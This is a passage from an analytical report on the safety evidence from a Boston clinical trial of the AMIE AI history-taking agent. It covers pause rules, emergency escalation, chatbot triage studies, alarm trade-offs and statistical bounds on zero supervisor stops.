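A protocol could, for example, require the investigator to pause recruitment if supervisors stop two of the first ten interviews. This hypothetical rule was not part of the Boston protocol. It would let everyone know beforehand what triggers a pause. The pause would begin as soon as supervisors stopped a second interview, without waiting for the tenth patient.

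How well the rule works depends on the true stop rate, *p*, which is the share of interviews that supervisors would stop if the trial went on indefinitely. If every interview has the same chance of a stop and none affects another, the number of stops in ten interviews follows the binomial distribution. The chance of no stops is (1 − *p*)^10. The chance of exactly one is 10 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^9, because the single stop can fall on any of the ten patients. The investigator pauses in all remaining cases:

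P(pause) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 − 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9

For a true stop rate of 2%, this gives 1 − 0.8171 − 0.1667 = 0.0162, or about 1.6%. For a rate of 20%, it gives 1 − 0.1074 − 0.2684 = 0.6242, or about 62%. The table adds some rates between these two and some above 20%.

| True stop rate | No stops in ten | Exactly one stop | Two or more (pause) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 81.7% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
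| 5% | 59.9% | 31.5% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 62.4% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 12.1% | 85.1% |

The rule seldom interrupts a trial in which stops are rare, but it is much worse at catching a bad system. If supervisors had to stop 20% of interviews, a rate no clinic would accept, the trial would still pass the pilot 38% of the time. At 10%, it would pass nearly three-quarters of the time. Even a pilot with no stops is weak evidence of safety, because about one pilot in nine would have none at a true stop rate of 20%.

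Boston's ten-patient pilot was too small to show that serious errors were rare. If AMIE makes a life-threatening error with one patient in a hundred, the chance of seeing at least one such error among ten patients is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%. The pilot could show that the screen sharing worked, that supervisors knew their job and that AMIE did not make mistakes constantly.

A stricter threshold of one stop would trigger a pause 89% of the time if the true stop rate were 20%, but also 18% of the time if it were only 2%. A larger pilot of thirty patients, with a pause after three stops, improves both figures, to about 96% and about 2%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of a pause would still be only 59%.

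The calculation also assumes that supervisors stop every interview they should. Suppose one in five interviews contains a danger that should end it, but supervisors stop only half of these because they miss some and leave others to the debrief. The stop rate is then 10%, and the chance of a pause falls from 62% to 26%. A loose reading of the clinical-harm criterion therefore unintentionally weakens the rule for pausing the study. Reading the transcripts, as the Boston team did, corrects this if the readers count the dangers themselves instead of relying on the supervisors' tally.

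Stops should also not all count equally. A workable protocol would count only stops for distress or clinical harm towards the threshold of two, so that two patients leaving early out of boredom would not halt a trial. It would also require a pause after any single error that could have caused death or lasting injury.

The investigator can also continue the rule beyond the pilot by applying it separately to each successive group of ten interviews, which gives a trial of 100 interviews ten chances to detect a problem. The probability of at least one pause is then about 59% for a true stop rate of 5% and 95% for a rate of 10%, compared with 9% and 26% for the pilot alone. False alarms also become more likely, and a trial with a true rate of 2% has a 15% chance of a needless pause. In a study of this size, a pause means some days of reading transcripts, a small burden compared with exposing ninety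 more patients to a fault that the first ten interviews did not reveal.

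## Escalation of symptoms that may signal an emergency

Getting a patient with a red-flag symptom to hospital takes more than ending the interview. Escalation has five steps. First, the patient has to mention the symptom, or the agent has to ask about it. Someone must then recognise it as a possible sign of danger, judge how soon it needs attention and tell the patient clearly what to do. Finally, the patient or a clinician has to act. A failure at any step can leave a sick person at home. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five work only about 77% of the time (0.95^5).

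### Chest pressure at the end of a chat

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man books a visit for heartburn after meals, and triage staff reasonably decide that he can wait three days. Half an hour into the chat, the AI agent tells him that he probably has acid reflux and asks if he has any other questions. He types that since yesterday he has also felt chest pressure when climbing stairs. New chest pressure on exertion can mean that a heart artery is becoming blocked, so he needs an ECG and blood tests that day.

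The patient almost didn't mention the pressure because he thought it was more of the same heartburn, and the agent had asked only about pain after meals. If he had ended the chat one message earlier, nobody would have known about it. An agent can reduce the risk of missing such a symptom by asking early in the chat about exertion and breathlessness whenever a patient has a complaint near the heart.

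A warning symptom is harder to recognize when it comes up late in the conversation, because the agent has already settled on an explanation and may attribute chest pressure, for example, to reflux. Doctors make the same mistake, known as premature closure. Brodeur and colleagues found a similar pattern in AMIE, whose working list of diagnoses improved over the course of successful conversations but not unsuccessful ones.

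The agent may also recognise the danger but misjudge how soon the patient needs care. It could add angina, chest pain from a narrowed heart artery, to its list of possible diagnoses and still treat the visit in three days as soon enough. A reviewer who checks only whether the list includes the right diagnosis would mark this conversation as a success.

The tentative phrasing that AMIE used in Boston suits a list of diagnoses, but "you may want to mention this to your doctor" would imply that this man can wait. He needs a short message containing only the instructions to call 911 now and not to drive himself.

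A patient whom the agent tells to seek emergency care may still not go, perhaps because his wife says it is only heartburn or because he is worried about the ambulance bill. If the agent alerts the clinic instead, a clinician has to see the alert in time. In the Boston study, clinicians did not always get to read the transcript before the visit, so a warning on its last page could have gone unread for days.

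### Where the patient is and who can answer

In the clinic, this man would be a few steps from a nurse and an ECG machine. In a remote text chat, the clinician may not know which city he is in. If he stops replying after his message about the chest pressure, nobody can send an ambulance without an address. He may not be at the one in his medical record, since he could be at work, staying with his daughter or, like one Boston participant on the day of her visit, out of state. The clinician also cannot rely on dialing 911 for him, because the call normally goes to an emergency centre near the caller.

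The obvious precaution is to ask at the start for the patient's phone number and the address where they are at that moment, while they can still type. The Boston team already had its participants' phone numbers, but Brodeur and colleagues do not say whether supervisors confirmed where patients were. The unpublished safety plans may have covered this check.

A clinician also has to be available to talk to a patient who reports chest pressure. Text does not show that the patient is grey and sweating, and a clinician on the phone can ask whether the pressure is there now and stay on the line until help arrives. An alert sent to a clinic inbox on a Friday evening may go unread until Monday. A clinic that offers AI interviews at night therefore needs a clinician on call then, or an agent that sends patients straight to the emergency services. It also needs a rule for unanswered calls, such as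 trying twice within five minutes and then requesting an ambulance to check on the patient.

### Triage staff, the agent and the supervisor

Clinic triage staff screen patients before the interview, based on the reason they give for the visit. Staff can send someone with crushing chest pain directly to hospital, but they cannot respond to a symptom that starts later or that the patient has not yet mentioned. They therefore made no mistake in letting the man with heartburn through.

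AMIE processes every message as it arrives, at any hour. Brodeur and colleagues write that it has been trained to suggest immediate action, such as an emergency room visit, citing the earlier studies with actors. Since the Boston version had no medical training of its own, "trained" must refer to earlier versions or, loosely, to its instructions. AMIE could only display such a suggestion on a screen, because it could not phone anyone.

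A supervisor can speak to the patient, ask the missing question and call for help, and Brodeur and colleagues mention two supervisor remarks about possible emergencies. But when several people are involved, each may assume that another has dealt with the problem. For example, the supervisor might see AMIE recommend the emergency department and assume the patient will go, while the treating clinician assumes the supervisor made sure. Vaira, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-First Framework for AI-Enabled Anamnesis in Head and Neck Surgery*, reviewed 50 studies of AI-supported history taking and called for cautious escalation of red flags and clear accountability. They also cite primary care research suggesting that clinicians' willingness to rely on such a tool's summaries depends partly on who is responsible for red flags. A protocol could make this clear by naming one person who remains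 responsible for the patient until another clinician has taken over.

The Boston trial barely tested escalation, because the clinic's triage had screened out patients with emergencies. The trial sent nobody to emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE's ability to handle such a patient safely in the real world "remains unstudied". They want studies without prior triage, among other safeguards, before an agent assesses patients on its own. In interviews with 20 of the patients, participants stressed that the chatbot was appropriate for primary care questions rather than emergencies.

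Repeating the trial with more patients would not close this gap, because the same triage would remove the same cases. Dropping the triage would be risky, and a small trial might still include no emergencies. If one patient in a hundred had an emergency, a trial of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none. A safer design would be for the agent to interview people already in an emergency department, with nurses nearby, and for researchers to compare its advice with the nurses' decisions.

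### What tests on written cases have found

Most recent evidence on language models and emergencies comes from vignettes, in which a researcher enters a complete written description of a patient and scores the model's reply. This tests the model's recognition and judgement and, to some extent, its wording. It doesn't test whether the model would elicit the symptom, since the researcher supplies it, or whether anyone would act on the reply.

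The best-known example concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of the launch in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and remarks from friends or family about how serious the problem was, which gave 960 responses in total. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers independently and agreed closely.

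ChatGPT Health undertriaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time recommending seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses came from only four written cases, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), none of the 128 responses undertriaged the emergency.

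ChatGPT Health's explanations show that it identified warning signs but misjudged their urgency. In the asthma case, it noted slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then dismissed the sign because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In some of the diabetic cases, it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but still advised care outside hospital. The man with chest pressure could receive a similar answer, since he too feels fairly well at the moment and may be getting worse.

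Remarks from friends and family also affected the recommendations, but only in borderline cases, where the physicians had accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. Adding a remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Just over half of all the changes in these cases were towards less urgent care, and most of the changed answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The odds ratio of 11.7 in the abstract makes the effect look larger than it is.

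A separate fault affected the banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which do not make that patient safer. A clinic should test such a trigger with irrelevant details added, because real patients often mention them.

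### The dispute over the 52%

According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continuously updates the model. Healthcare Brew (2026) also quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer does not address the finding, because Ramaswamy and colleagues tested advice on urgency, and they quote OpenAI's own description of the tool as meant to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician".

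Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) raise a more substantial objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They point out that the test resembled an exam, because ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. They gave the same 60 cases, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances, to six other models in several formats. On the four emergency cases, the models undertriaged in 17% of responses under the original instructions. The figure was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's language and let the models answer in prose, but 21% when the models had to choose a letter for the same rewritten cases.

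The prose answers explain much of the difference. Every answer scored as undertriage had advised the patient to see someone the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the prose answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to check or report. For the diabetic patient without laboratory results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or could not be checked. In a real conversation, the patient would reply and the model could then revise its advice.

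Format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in prose. Two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats.

This is good evidence against treating 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but much weaker evidence that chatbots are safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they have withdrawn their earlier, broader claim that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. The asthma case without measurements remained a problem in every format, and in prose none of the 12 answers counted as sending the patient to the emergency department at once. Fraile Navarro and colleagues doubt that he needed to go immediately,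 and a physician who audited a sample of answers agreed, whereas Ramaswamy's three physicians had judged that he did. All four physicians co-wrote the papers they made these judgements for, so an outside panel would be useful.

Conditional advice also has a drawback that neither scoring method measures. "Go to the emergency department if the tightness returns" leaves the urgency to be judged by the patient, who may be frightened, short of breath or asleep when it returns. A diagnostic dialogue agent can do better by asking about the symptom, waiting for the answer and then giving a plain instruction. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests of this kind of exchange, with scripted patient replies.

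### Other models, and data from patients

Newer models still undertriage some written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 8, and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 11. They recognised all the warning signs in 44, 39 and 34 cases respectively, so the models that missed signs in more cases also undertriaged more often. These differences matter for any trial that changes its model partway through, as the Boston trial did.

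A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has undertriaged an emergency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which the chatbots triaged 112 written psychiatric cases and rated their confidence in each answer. They undertriaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence every time. A clinician who checked only the cases in which the agent was unsure would therefore miss such mistakes.

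Fewer studies use data from real patients. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (2023) used data from 37 emergency department patients. Judged against physicians' assessments, ChatGPT 4.0 gave unsafe triage advice in 8 cases (22%), ChatGPT 3.5 in 15 (41%), and Ada, an older kind of symptom checker, in 5 (14%). Both ChatGPT versions are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

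A newer study in *Science* used records of patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians at diagnosis, starting from the limited information available at triage. The model worked from notes staff had already written and did not talk to patients. The researchers scored diagnosis rather than urgency, and the ketoacidosis cases show that a model can diagnose a condition correctly but misjudge how urgent it is.

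None of these tests had a patient with a possible emergency describe it to the model in conversation. People may well do worse than written cases suggest. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied advice even when it was correct. But they can also do better, because they can answer a question that a written case leaves open.

### The price of catching more emergencies

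An agent could catch every emergency by sending every patient to hospital, so the difficulty is catching emergencies without raising too many false alarms. Suppose an agent interviews 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have an emergency. It has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it raises an alarm for 90% of emergencies, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it raises no alarm for 95% of the other patients.

- Emergencies caught: 10 × 0.90 = 9
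- Emergencies missed: 10 − 9 = 1
- False alarms: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5, or about 50

Staff receive about 59 alarms, of which only 9 (roughly 15%) are real. The assumed sensitivity is realistic or optimistic, because the best model in the comparison on breathing problems gave correct or acceptable advice in 42 of 50 high-risk cases (84%).

Someone has to respond quickly to all 59 alarms because the 9 real ones look like the false ones. At ten minutes per phone call, this would take about ten hours of a clinician's time per 1,000 interviews. A practice with as many urgent care visits as the one in Boston would get two or three alarms a week. That workload is manageable, though each call interrupts other work. The greater danger is that a nurse who has just made several needless calls may be slower to make the next one. Even if the agent performs exactly as assumed, there is a 43% chance that any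 five alarms in a row will all be false.

Sending every patient who triggers an alarm straight to the emergency department would avoid that delay, but about 50 people would make a frightening, expensive and unnecessary trip. Phoning patients first would spare most of them, but a tired clinician might persuade someone having a heart attack to wait. The rule could depend on whether the symptom is still present. A patient with ongoing chest pressure should call 911 without waiting for a phone call, while a nurse could first phone a patient whose symptom has passed.

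The clinic could also make the agent more cautious. If sensitivity rose to 99% and specificity fell to 80%, the agent would catch almost all 10 emergencies but raise 198 false alarms. That is nearly 150 more false alarms to catch about one more emergency. The change may be worthwhile if a supervisor is already on the call and can settle most alarms with two spoken questions, but it is much harder to justify if every alarm requires finding a clinician and phoning a patient at home.

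An alarm's usefulness also depends on how many of the patients who use the agent have emergencies. The table holds sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 95% and varies only the number of emergencies.

| Emergencies per 1,000 interviews | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 49% |

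When staff triage patients well before the interview, an alarm from the agent is less likely to be real. In a clinic where staff have already screened out nearly all emergencies, as in Boston, at most one alarm in fifty might be real. Without that triage, about half the alarms might be real, but the agent would also miss five emergencies per 1,000 interviews instead of fewer than one.

A patient whose emergency the agent missed is the hardest to find, because no alarm prompts anyone to call. The clinic would have to follow up the roughly 940 people for whom the agent raised no alarm, for instance by checking whether any of them went to hospital within the next week. Even then, catching 9 of 10 emergencies would be compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

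## What the supervisors in the AMIE trial did, and what the counts show

Brodeur and colleagues report that no supervisor in the Boston trial stopped an interview on safety grounds, based on 100 completed conversations. The supervisors returned a survey for every patient, so this result is not due to missing forms. They did speak to a few patients about something AMIE had written or left unclear. Of the 114 sessions that patients began, 14 were not completed.

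The useful figure is the number of safety stops among all 114 sessions. A conversation that a supervisor stops is not completed, so the count among completed conversations would be zero in any trial, however dangerous the software. Brodeur and colleagues sort the 14 unfinished sessions by cause, and none was a safety stop, so the count among all 114 is also zero. Some of those 14 patients may have exchanged only a few messages with AMIE, which gives a supervisor little reason to step in, so 100 is the more cautious denominator for calculations. News reports on the *Lancet* version use 98, the number of patients who also attended their visit, and this makes almost no difference.

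### Three remarks in the March preprint

Brodeur and colleagues list three occasions on which a supervisor made a remark to a patient without ending the interview. They report that these remarks came "during or at the conclusion of" the conversation, but do not say which came during it and which at the end.

In one case the supervisor, who could see the whole conversation, thought it had not ruled out a condition that might have been an emergency, and asked the patient about symptoms. The patient did not have the condition, but the supervisor could not have known that beforehand. Either AMIE had not asked the question, or the patient's answer had left the supervisor unsure.

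In another case the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Doctors routinely end a consultation with such advice, such as telling someone with a stomach upset to go to hospital if the pain moves to the lower right side or a fever starts. It is especially important for a patient who may wait up to five days for a visit. Brodeur and colleagues do not say whether AMIE's advice had been missing, vague or wrong. Wrong advice would be by far the worst, since a patient might rely on it.

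The remaining remark corrected AMIE's statement that an operation was still to come, when the patient had already had it. Such a mistake can affect a diagnosis. If a patient has a swollen calf, for example, an operation three weeks ago makes a blood clot in the leg considerably more likely. Brodeur and colleagues do not explain the mistake. One plausible cause is that the training data of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind AMIE when the trial began in April 2025, ended in January of that year. Unless its instructions give today's date, a language model may treat an operation in March 2025 as a future event. If that was the cause, the mistake was likely to recur with other patients who had recent operations, but the developers could fix it with one line of instructions.

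Two of the three remarks therefore concerned possible emergencies, although triage staff had already judged that the patients did not need emergency care. The supervisors never used their power to stop a chat, but these two remarks show that they contributed clinical judgement to the trial. Neither remark shows that AMIE endangered anyone.

The count of three probably understates what the supervisors added, because physicians who debrief a hundred patients about their symptoms will surely clarify something for more than three of them. The supervisors' survey covered the presence and type of safety interruptions, and Brodeur and colleagues do not describe a separate form for remarks, so the count may depend on what individual supervisors chose to write down.

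### A higher count in October

The reports on the *Lancet* version give different numbers. According to TechTarget, out of 98 cases, the researchers flagged one hallucination and provided clinical clarification in five. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* gives the same numbers but says supervisors "added missing clinical information" in the five cases. Missing information points to a gap in what AMIE asked or wrote, whereas a supervisor may clarify a good explanation because the patient misread it.

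It is also unclear how many conversations these numbers cover. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says the supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats. That wording allows for a total of five, if the hallucination occurred in one of the five conversations with a clarification.

The wrongly dated operation in the preprint is very likely the one hallucination in the *Lancet* figures, because it was a false statement about the patient's history. The two remarks about emergencies would then be among the five clarifications, leaving three new ones. Those three cannot come from additional patients, since the *Lancet* analysis covers slightly fewer people than the preprint did. TechTarget gives no reason for the change. The researchers may have reread the supervisors' notes during peer review and applied a broader definition, or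 they may have moved some comments from the debrief into the count.

At a rate of three remarks in 100 interviews, the 1,452 urgent care visits that the practice scheduled during the study would have produced about 44 remarks, compared with about 89 at a rate of six in 98. Whichever figure is right, a summary that mentions only that there were no safety stops leaves out the events that developers can use to work out what to improve.

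### The sessions that did not finish

Brodeur and colleagues report a completion rate of 87.7% (100 of 114). Protocol deviations or technical trouble on the patient's side ended seven sessions, system failures ended five, and two patients turned out to have a concern that the study excluded.

The group of seven combines technical problems, such as a patient's microphone not working, with protocol deviations. A protocol deviation is a departure from the study's rules, which could be a missed signature or something that affects safety. Brodeur and colleagues do not count the two separately, so readers cannot tell how many of the seven were deviations.

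The five system failures were technical problems that affected 4.4% of sessions, which is above the highest rate of safety stops consistent with the trial's results. AMIE ran on research infrastructure with too little computing power, so a commercial service would probably fail less often. Even if a system writes nothing false, it can harm a patient by failing to respond. For example, a woman who has just described numbness in one arm and then sees a frozen screen does not know whether anyone has read her message. In Boston, a physician was on the video call and could speak to the patient. If a clinic had used AMIE for all 1,452 visits and it had failed at the same rate, about 64 sessions would have been affected. The clinic would need a way to notice these failures and phone the patients.

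The two excluded patients, one with a pregnancy-related concern and the other with a mental health concern, are the most informative of the fourteen. Neither session counted as a safety stop, because the stopping criteria did not include concerns outside the study's scope. But in practice, both interviews ended because AMIE was about to work in a field where nobody had approved or tested it with patients.

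Brodeur and colleagues do not say who noticed the excluded concern, or whether AMIE responded appropriately before the session ended. The supervisor, the only clinician present, may have noticed it, or AMIE could have recognised the subject itself. If neither had noticed, the conversation would have continued. A future version of AMIE could refer such patients to a clinician automatically. A copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah lists the exclusions by the reason for the visit, and people may well give a receptionist a different reason when the real one is pregnancy or mental health.

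Removing these two patients also affects how to interpret the count of zero safety stops. A conversation about mental health is more likely than most to raise an immediate concern about self-harm, and one about pregnancy can involve bleeding or severe pain that needs care the same day. Some of the conversations most likely to end in a safety stop may therefore have been removed from the study under another label. Counting both removals as safety stops gives a rate of 2 in 114, or 1.8%. That rate would be too harsh as a measure of AMIE's safety, since nothing suggests that AMIE wrote anything harmful to either patient, but it would better reflect how often a clinic needs a way to take a patient out of the AI interview.

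### Harm as the treating clinicians saw it

The treating clinicians judged the preparation with AMIE separately, in surveys after the visit. Of the 60 surveys they returned, 44 came from clinicians who had read the transcript or summary, and the harm ratings come from these 44. The percentages convert to 25 surveys that rated the preparation "harmless", 5 "somewhat harmless", 13 neutral, 1 "somewhat harmful" and none "very harmful".

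One of the 44 ratings was adverse, which is somewhat reassuring. The 13 neutral ratings are harder to interpret. On a scale from harmful to harmless, a clinician with no complaint would be expected to choose "harmless", but one who found the question odd might choose the middle. The other 54 visits have no rating, because the clinician either returned no survey or had not read the material. Clinicians who were indifferent to AMIE or irritated by it may have been the least likely to reply.

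The single "somewhat harmful" rating seems to come from the lymphoma case. Libnanews' *AMIE: Medical AI tested prior to consultation*, a news report on the *Lancet* version, links the rating to this case and says the clinician feared the mention of lymphoma had caused anxiety. TechTarget describes the same event without linking it to the rating. If Libnanews is right, the only harm a clinician reported came from a list of diagnoses that may have been medically correct, and it was discovered at the visit, when the supervisor was no longer involved.

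The ten treating clinicians who had seen the most study patients gave a more favourable account of anxiety when Brodeur and colleagues interviewed them. They said patients who had used AMIE were better organised and less anxious than patients who had searched their symptoms online, because AMIE had given them information about their own case. Both accounts can be true, since an explanation may calm most patients but frighten the few whose list of possible diagnoses includes cancer, and an average over all patients would hide those few.

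The paper also reports a safety rating that is easy to confuse with these. Physicians who did not know who had written each management plan compared AMIE's plans with those of the treating clinicians and found no significant difference in safety. Patients never saw AMIE's plans, so this comparison does not measure whether the conversations harmed them.

A chart review of the two patients who missed their appointment found no harm. The check was worthwhile because an AI interviewer could persuade someone to stay at home by making a serious complaint sound minor. Nothing suggests that AMIE did this, since one patient missed the visit because of state law and the other because they had recovered. Brodeur and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually engaged in their care, which would also keep missed visits rare.

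For the other 98 patients, the researchers read eight weeks of records to establish the final diagnosis. They could have used the same records to count emergency visits, hospital admissions and delayed diagnoses, but the paper's main results don't include these counts. The trial's evidence on harm is therefore mostly what supervisors noticed during the interview and what fewer than half of the treating clinicians reported afterwards.

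### How much a zero can rule out

As with the ten-patient pilot, the chance that *n* interviews pass without a stop is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true stop rate. For a hundred interviews, that chance is 37% if the true rate is 1%, 13% if it is 2%, and 0.6% if it is 5%. The Boston result is therefore quite compatible with a stop rate of 1% but hardly compatible with a rate of 5%.

To find the highest rate that a zero leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a run without stops would have only a 5% chance:

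(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.05^0.01 = 2.95%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty trials of this size would finish without a stop.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. Taking logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05). The right side is very close to −3, and when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. For a hundred interviews, that is 3%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this shortcut, now known as the rule of three, for medical readers in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

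Some researchers prefer a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula raises the upper limit to 3.6%. With no events, the lower limit is zero either way, so the one-sided figure is a reasonable choice if the author states that it is one-sided.

| Interviews without a stop | Upper limit, one-sided 95% | Upper limit, two-sided 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
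| 10 | 25.9% | 30.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

In the Boston practice, a stop rate of 2.95% would mean about 43 stopped interviews over the 1,452 urgent care visits of the study period. A hundred interviews are too few to determine whether the true number would be 43, five or zero.

Brodeur and colleagues do not give an interval for the zero stops in their results, although they give intervals for other proportions. They report, for example, that raters correctly guessed the source of a plan in 59.18% of 98 cases, with an interval from 49.45% to 68.91%. These limits match the common textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), in which *p* is the observed proportion and *n* is the number of cases. When *p* is zero, the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, as if a hundred interviews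 without a stop had proved that a stop can never happen. The exact calculation avoids this error because its upper limit is above zero.

They argue that a hundred patients are enough for the primary outcomes of safety and feasibility. That is fair for feasibility, and the number is also enough to show that supervisors have to stop fewer than one conversation in ten, which nobody could have assumed beforehand. But it is far too small to assess the risk of rare and serious errors. To bring the upper limit on the rate of stops down to 1 in 1,000, a trial would need 2,995 interviews without a stop. This would take about twenty years at the Boston pace of a hundred completed interviews in about eight months, or about a year and a half if every urgent care visit at the practice began with an AMIE interview.

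With one stop, researchers would need about 4,740 interviews, rather than 3,000, to reach the same limit. A trial planned for exactly 3,000 can therefore reach it only if there are no stops, and even a very safe system would often have at least one. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, there would be a 78% chance of at least one stop in 3,000 interviews.

The same kind of calculation gives a range for the events that did occur. The table uses exact two-sided 95% intervals.

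| Event | Count | Rate | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety stop | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0 to 3.6% |
| Supervisor remark, March preprint | 3 of 100 | 3.0% | 0.6 to 8.5% |
| Chat with a correction or clarification, October reports, highest reading | 6 of 98 | 6.1% | 2.3 to 12.9% |
| Session ended by protocol deviation or patient's technical trouble | 7 of 114 | 6.1% | 2.5 to 12.2% |
| Session ended by system failure | 5 of 114 | 4.4% | 1.4 to 9.9% |
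| Excluded concern found during the session | 2 of 114 | 1.8% | 0.2 to 6.2% |
| Preparation with AMIE rated "somewhat harmful" | 1 of 44 | 2.3% | 0.1 to 12.0% |

The ranges for remarks overlap heavily, so the statistics alone could not distinguish a system that needs a comment in 3% of interviews from one that needs it in 6%. But the March and October figures describe the same conversations, so the difference between them must come from a change in what the researchers counted, not from chance.

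All of these ranges account only for chance variation. The 2.95% limit applies to the rate at which supervisors stopped interviews, and it applies to the rate of dangerous conversations only if supervisors recognised every one. The calculation also assumes that the hundred interviews were alike, independent and typical of the patients to whom the result is applied, and the Boston trial departed from each of these assumptions.

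### One trial, two models

The trial switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash after 50 encounters, so the hundred interviews tested two systems. For either model alone, the count of zero covers about 50 interviews, and the upper limit on the rate is 5.8%.

Pooling the halves is reasonable if the models behave almost identically, as the team expected, but the absence of stops cannot confirm that they do. If Flash's true stop rate were 4%, there would still be a 13% chance of no stops in its 50 interviews.

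The 2.95% figure remains roughly valid as an upper limit on the average of the two rates, but that average could hide a considerable difference. If supervisors would never have needed to stop Pro, a rate of 5.8% for Flash would fit the data as well as a rate of 2.95% for both. The difference also matters for any later system, because a hospital would deploy the newer version and would need the rate for that version alone.

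The three remarks could not settle the question either, even if Brodeur and colleagues had said which model was running each time, because all three could easily have occurred with the same model by chance.

The decisions may also not be independent, because only seven physicians made them. Suppose one physician was very reluctant to interrupt. All of that physician's interviews would be less likely to be stopped, and they would add less information than the same number of interviews divided among many supervisors. Statisticians correct for this by using a smaller effective sample size. If each supervisor oversaw about 14 of the hundred interviews, and decisions by the same supervisor had a modest correlation of 0.05, the hundred interviews would provide about as much information as 60 independent ones. The upper limit would then rise to about 4.9%. The 0.05 correlation is an assumption,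 and nobody can estimate it from this trial because all seven supervisors recorded the same answer every time.

### Patients who were not a random sample

Brodeur and colleagues describe the study as including "all-comers", meaning patients with both telehealth and office visits. According to the registration, as Syfrah reproduces it, the participants were a non-probability sample, meaning they were not selected at random. There were 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. The 140 patients who agreed by phone equal just under 10% of that number, and the 100 who completed the interview equal 7%. The other visits were presumably by patients who did not qualify, did not own a computer, did not answer the phone or did not want to talk to a chatbot.

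The volunteers resembled the clinic's other urgent care patients in sex and ethnicity. Women made up 68% of participants and 74% of all urgent care visits, while White patients made up 49% of participants and 52% of visits. Brodeur and colleagues take this as a sign that the results generalise. But age probably matters more than sex or ethnicity in whether an AI interview goes wrong, and the participants were clearly younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

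About 38 of the 98 patients in the analysis stated an age of 50 or over. Another 10% of participants did not state their age, so the group may have been slightly larger. With no stops in 38 interviews, the upper limit on the stop rate for this group is about 7.6%. A clinic whose patients are mostly over 60 would need better evidence before applying the 2.95% limit to them.

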